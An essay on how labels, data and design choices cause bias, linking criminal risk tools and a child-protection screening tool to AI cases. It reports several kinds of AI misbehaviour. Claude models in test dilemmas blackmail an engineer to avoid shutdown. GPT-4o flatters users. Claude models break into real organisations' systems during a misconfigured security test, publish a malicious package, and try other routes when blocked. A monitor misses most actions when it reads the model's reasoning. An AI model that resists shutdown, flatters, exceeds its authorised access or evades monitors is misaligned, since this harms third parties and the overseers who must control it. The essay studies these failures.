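| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal counts for 80%, user ratings for 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Each counts for 50% | 6.0 | 7.0 |

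With the second set of weights, training favours the flattering answer, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

Approval resembles re-arrest as a label, though OpenAI does not make this comparison. Both are easy to record and related to what the developer cares about, but differ from it in a predictable direction. Before the release, OpenAI also tested the update on a small number of users and measured, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of data had helped cause the problem, so good results were weak evidence that the model was sound. The Broward County table has the same weakness because it relies on arrests twice.

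There was also evidence from expert testers, some of whom thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that it will add such tests and block a release over problems with behaviour even when the figures look good. The nearest equivalent for a county would be a survey of released defendants, which could reveal a problem that doesn't show up in arrest data.

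The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about labels than the health study. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the label and measured the result, whereas OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. It fixed the problem by withdrawing the whole update, so it remains unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

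### Whether the data or the model is at fault

In June 2020 AI researchers argued publicly over how much bias comes from data. The dispute was about PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white face.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people. LeCun argued that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

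LeCun replied that he had never called data the only cause. According to The Gradient, which collected the exchange, he listed five causes: the data, the features (inputs that developers design), the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems, because they learn their own features from raw inputs. His critics answered that developers also choose the objective and the training method, and that some systems amplify bias in the data.

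The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reports that PULSE's developers, like LeCun, blamed racially imbalanced data and retrained the system on a more diverse set. Its accuracy with respect to race then ranged from 79% to 90%, so more diverse data did not eliminate the errors.

An example illustrates the critics' point about amplification. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well come from many different faces, 60% of them light-skinned and 40% dark-skinned. A program that always returns the most likely skin tone will return a light-skinned face every time, while one that picks a possible face at random will do so 60% of the time. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the developer's choice of rule.

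*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) gives two more examples of design choices that can make a model less accurate for under-represented groups. One is the length of training. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so stopping early can reduce accuracy more for groups with few examples. The other is differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise during training. The noise obscures a pattern more easily when few people share it.

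Hooker also doubts that developers can rely on repairing the data. *Bias in the Machine* summarises two conditions for such a repair: developers must know in advance which sensitive characteristic is causing the harm, and they must have complete and reliable records of it. Even then, the model may infer the characteristic from other inputs, as a risk assessment tool can infer race from a person's neighbourhood.

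The disagreement is partly about the word "data", which can mean the sample or the label. PULSE had an unbalanced sample, so adding more varied faces was a sensible repair. The health algorithm had a poor label, and the manufacturer found the same bias in a sample of 3.7 million people. Similarly, a county that collected ten times as many arrest records would predict arrest more precisely without learning more about offending. Choosing a label is both a design decision and a decision about data, so the health case supports both LeCun and his critics.

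LeCun's list, though not written about courts, covers many of the explanations for disparities in risk scores. Police records fall under data, the choice to predict re-arrest under the objective, and judges' overrides under deployment. The list leaves out real differences in reoffending and the conflict between fairness measures. Both can produce disparities even when the data and the model have no faults, so an agency that looked only for such faults could keep searching after it had found them all.

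### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can also improve a test result without fixing the cause of the failure. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier experiments with fictional ethical dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes chose seriously harmful actions. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's emails learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and blackmailed him over an affair.

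The team first tried the obvious fix, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training a Claude model on responses in which it did not take the harmful option. They then tried other training data and measured each version's average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
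| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reasoned about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who faced an ethical dilemma themselves | about 1% |

Training on the dilemmas improved the test result, but separate automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour did not show a matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky for that reason. Once a model has been trained on cases like the test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

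The advice data looked much less like the test. A user described a difficult situation, and the model had to give thoughtful advice but took no action itself. Training on this data matched the best result with a dataset about 28 times smaller, and the resulting model also did best on the wider audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

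The team thinks earlier safety training covered too few kinds of situation. It consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests let the model act on its own with tools such as email. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Two findings support this explanation. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.

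Kutasov and colleagues do not discuss fairness measures, but their first repair resembles a constraint that equalises error rates. An agency can equalise error rates measured from arrests while those measured from actual offending remain unequal, because the constraint does not change policing. In both cases, the figure the developer worked on improves more than what it was supposed to represent.

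The two cases differ in three ways. First, when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal error rates must be unequal on another measure. A model faces no such trade-off between a blackmail test and a wider audit, and the advice training improved results on both. Second, blackmail is wrong in itself, so reducing it on the test is a real if narrow gain, while a gap in false positive rates can arise from accurate scores. Third, Claude's first repair did not carry over to new situations, whereas a constraint based on arrests uses a poor measure even in the county it was designed for. A closer match to Claude's case is a tool that developers have tuned to one county and that fails in the next.

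Still, both cases support keeping some tests separate from the repair. If a developer adjusts a tool until Black and white defendants have equal false positive rates for re-arrest, the county could check it on missed court dates, or on Hispanic defendants, whom the adjustment didn't cover. Direct training can be enough when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training sensible against a specific jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. The swapped formulas in OxRec were also a narrow fault, and swapping them back corrected it.

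The team's evidence is limited. Most of the experiments used smaller Claude models, the audits covered a finite set of situations, and the team does not fully understand why some kinds of training carry over better than others.

### A child protection tool and the people who use it

How staff use a tool can also change an agency's decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses the family's records from child protection, the courts, the jail and other county services, but it does not use race as an input.

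The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above 17 and the report includes a child aged 16 or under, investigation becomes the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. For most other reports, the screener sees the score and decides whether to investigate.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. In the simplest before-and-after comparison, the investigation rate fell by about 4 points for Black children and by less than 1 point for white children. The gap in removals within three months narrowed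 by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Both reductions came mainly from high-risk reports, where investigation was usually the default.

Another change in the county at the same time could have produced some of this. To check this for removals, the researchers used reports of abuse, as opposed to neglect, as a comparison group. State law requires the county to investigate every abuse report, so the tool could not affect that decision. The result was similar. They could not make the same check for investigations, but the racial gap had not been following a different trend before the county introduced the tool.

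Rittenhouse and colleagues relate their study to research on courts, including the work on Kentucky and Virginia. Kentucky's lenient default widened the racial gap because judges followed it unevenly. Allegheny's default was strict, yet the gap narrowed. Before the tool, screeners treated reports with the same score differently by race. Afterward, the racial gap varied less from screener to screener, which suggests that their decisions became more consistent. These results fit the earlier argument that a tool reduces disparity when its recommendations, combined with people's overrides, produce a smaller gap than people produced without it.

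The tool alone might have produced a larger racial disparity. Another study, reported by Medical Xpress (2022), estimated that if the tool had selected a comparable share of calls without human involvement, it would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of other children. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that comparison purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to run without people. The comparison is still useful to a county considering removing its screeners. The news report also described advocates' fear that other agencies would use such tools with little human involvement, as in criminal justice, although judges can usually override a score.

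Using the tool better does not correct bias in its label, however. Caseworkers and courts decide on removals, so a prediction of removal includes any bias in their decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan, where calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. If Allegheny's decisions have a similar bias, the tool overstates the risk in Black families. The study found that false positives and false negatives fell for both groups, but it used removals to identify errors, so biased removals would distort that result too.

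The comparison of Black and white children also leaves out other groups. HRDAG (2023), which investigated the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), criticised predictors that in its view place families under permanent suspicion. The ACLU and the US Justice Department were particularly concerned about parents with disabilities. A smaller racial gap does not show whether the tool treats these parents fairly, just as similar re-arrest rates for Black and white defendants did not show how well COMPAS worked for Hispanic defendants.

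### A misconfigured test and the models' own conduct

Sometimes the conditions of use and the system itself are both at fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment added a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

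In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. If that were the full explanation, isolating the tests properly would be enough to fix the problem. By September, Anthropic had changed its view and also faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

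It reached this view partly by editing the evidence at points in the original record and rerunning the models from there. When the signs that the system was real became clearer, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue.

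Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. Fixing the configuration was therefore the quickest way to prevent a repeat, but it didn't change how the models would tend to act the next time a safeguard fails. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably overestimates, because the testing system actively tries to provoke misbehaviour. The models were also right this time when they concluded that they were in a simulation.

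The company found no single cause in the models' training, but it regrets leaving one set of exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5. These exercises made a task impossible and rewarded a model only for accepting this and stopping. The company left them out because they seemed to make the model lazy and because employees preferred the version without them. Its tests at the time showed only a small decline in behaviour. A later version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Like the developer of GPT-4o, the company gave more weight to people's liking for a model than to a weak warning sign, although neither company makes this comparison.

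One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, had a further weakness in that it relied on the reasoning of the system it was checking. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the situation as a simulation, and about 50% when it could not. A county has a similar problem if it looks for biased policing by validating a tool against re-arrest, because the police make those arrests.

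Anthropic does not mention risk assessment tools, but OxRec also had two separate faults: correcting its code would not have made weights derived from data on Swedish prisoners suit Dutch suspects. The comparison is limited because OxRec only produces a number, while Mythos 5 could take actions. When Anthropic simulated a safeguard that blocked its actions, the model often tried a slightly different route. A safeguard for such a system has to work even when the system tries other routes.

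Anthropic was assessing its own models and training, so outside checks matter. It has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the records and its employees for an independent investigation.

### One system for people who want different things

Even a chatbot without these faults would have to serve people who disagree about how it should behave. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". The fairness theorems, which OpenAI does not cite, apply to only a small part of this problem, although it seems similar to the conflict between fairness measures.

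The theorems concern predictions of a yes-or-no outcome for groups with different base rates. They would apply, for example, to a model that predicts whether users will approve of a chatbot's answers. If one group approves of 70% of answers and another approves of 50%, the model will treat the two groups unequally on at least one fairness measure unless its predictions are perfect. This limits how evenly the model can predict approval, but it does not determine which answers the chatbot should give.

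Perfect prediction would remove the conflict between fairness measures, but not the conflict among users who disagree about what a good answer is. Suppose that 60% of users want blunt criticism of their writing and 40% want gentle encouragement. A chatbot with only one style, trained to win as much approval as possible, will be blunt with everyone, even with perfect predictions of each user's preference.

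Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem in economics is closer to this problem. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Even this theorem applies only partly, because a developer may also use information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

Offering two styles would settle the disagreement about criticism, but separate settings are not a general solution. A chatbot trained to win each user's approval could become better at flattering that user, which would make the GPT-4o problem worse. Some requests, such as for help with a threatening letter, also affect other people, so the user's preference cannot be the only one that counts.

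Both kinds of conflict require someone to make a choice that more data will not settle. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues that people have to decide which formal definition of fairness should take priority, because the definitions tend to exclude one another. Deciding how much users' ratings should count for a chatbot is the same sort of choice.

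Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that examples of good behaviour do not settle such choices either. They trained models on documents about a written set of principles before the usual training on examples. Two models that then received identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the principles in the documents. Two developers can therefore use the same examples and still produce chatbots with different values, so users who want to know what a company has chosen need to see its principles as well as its examples.
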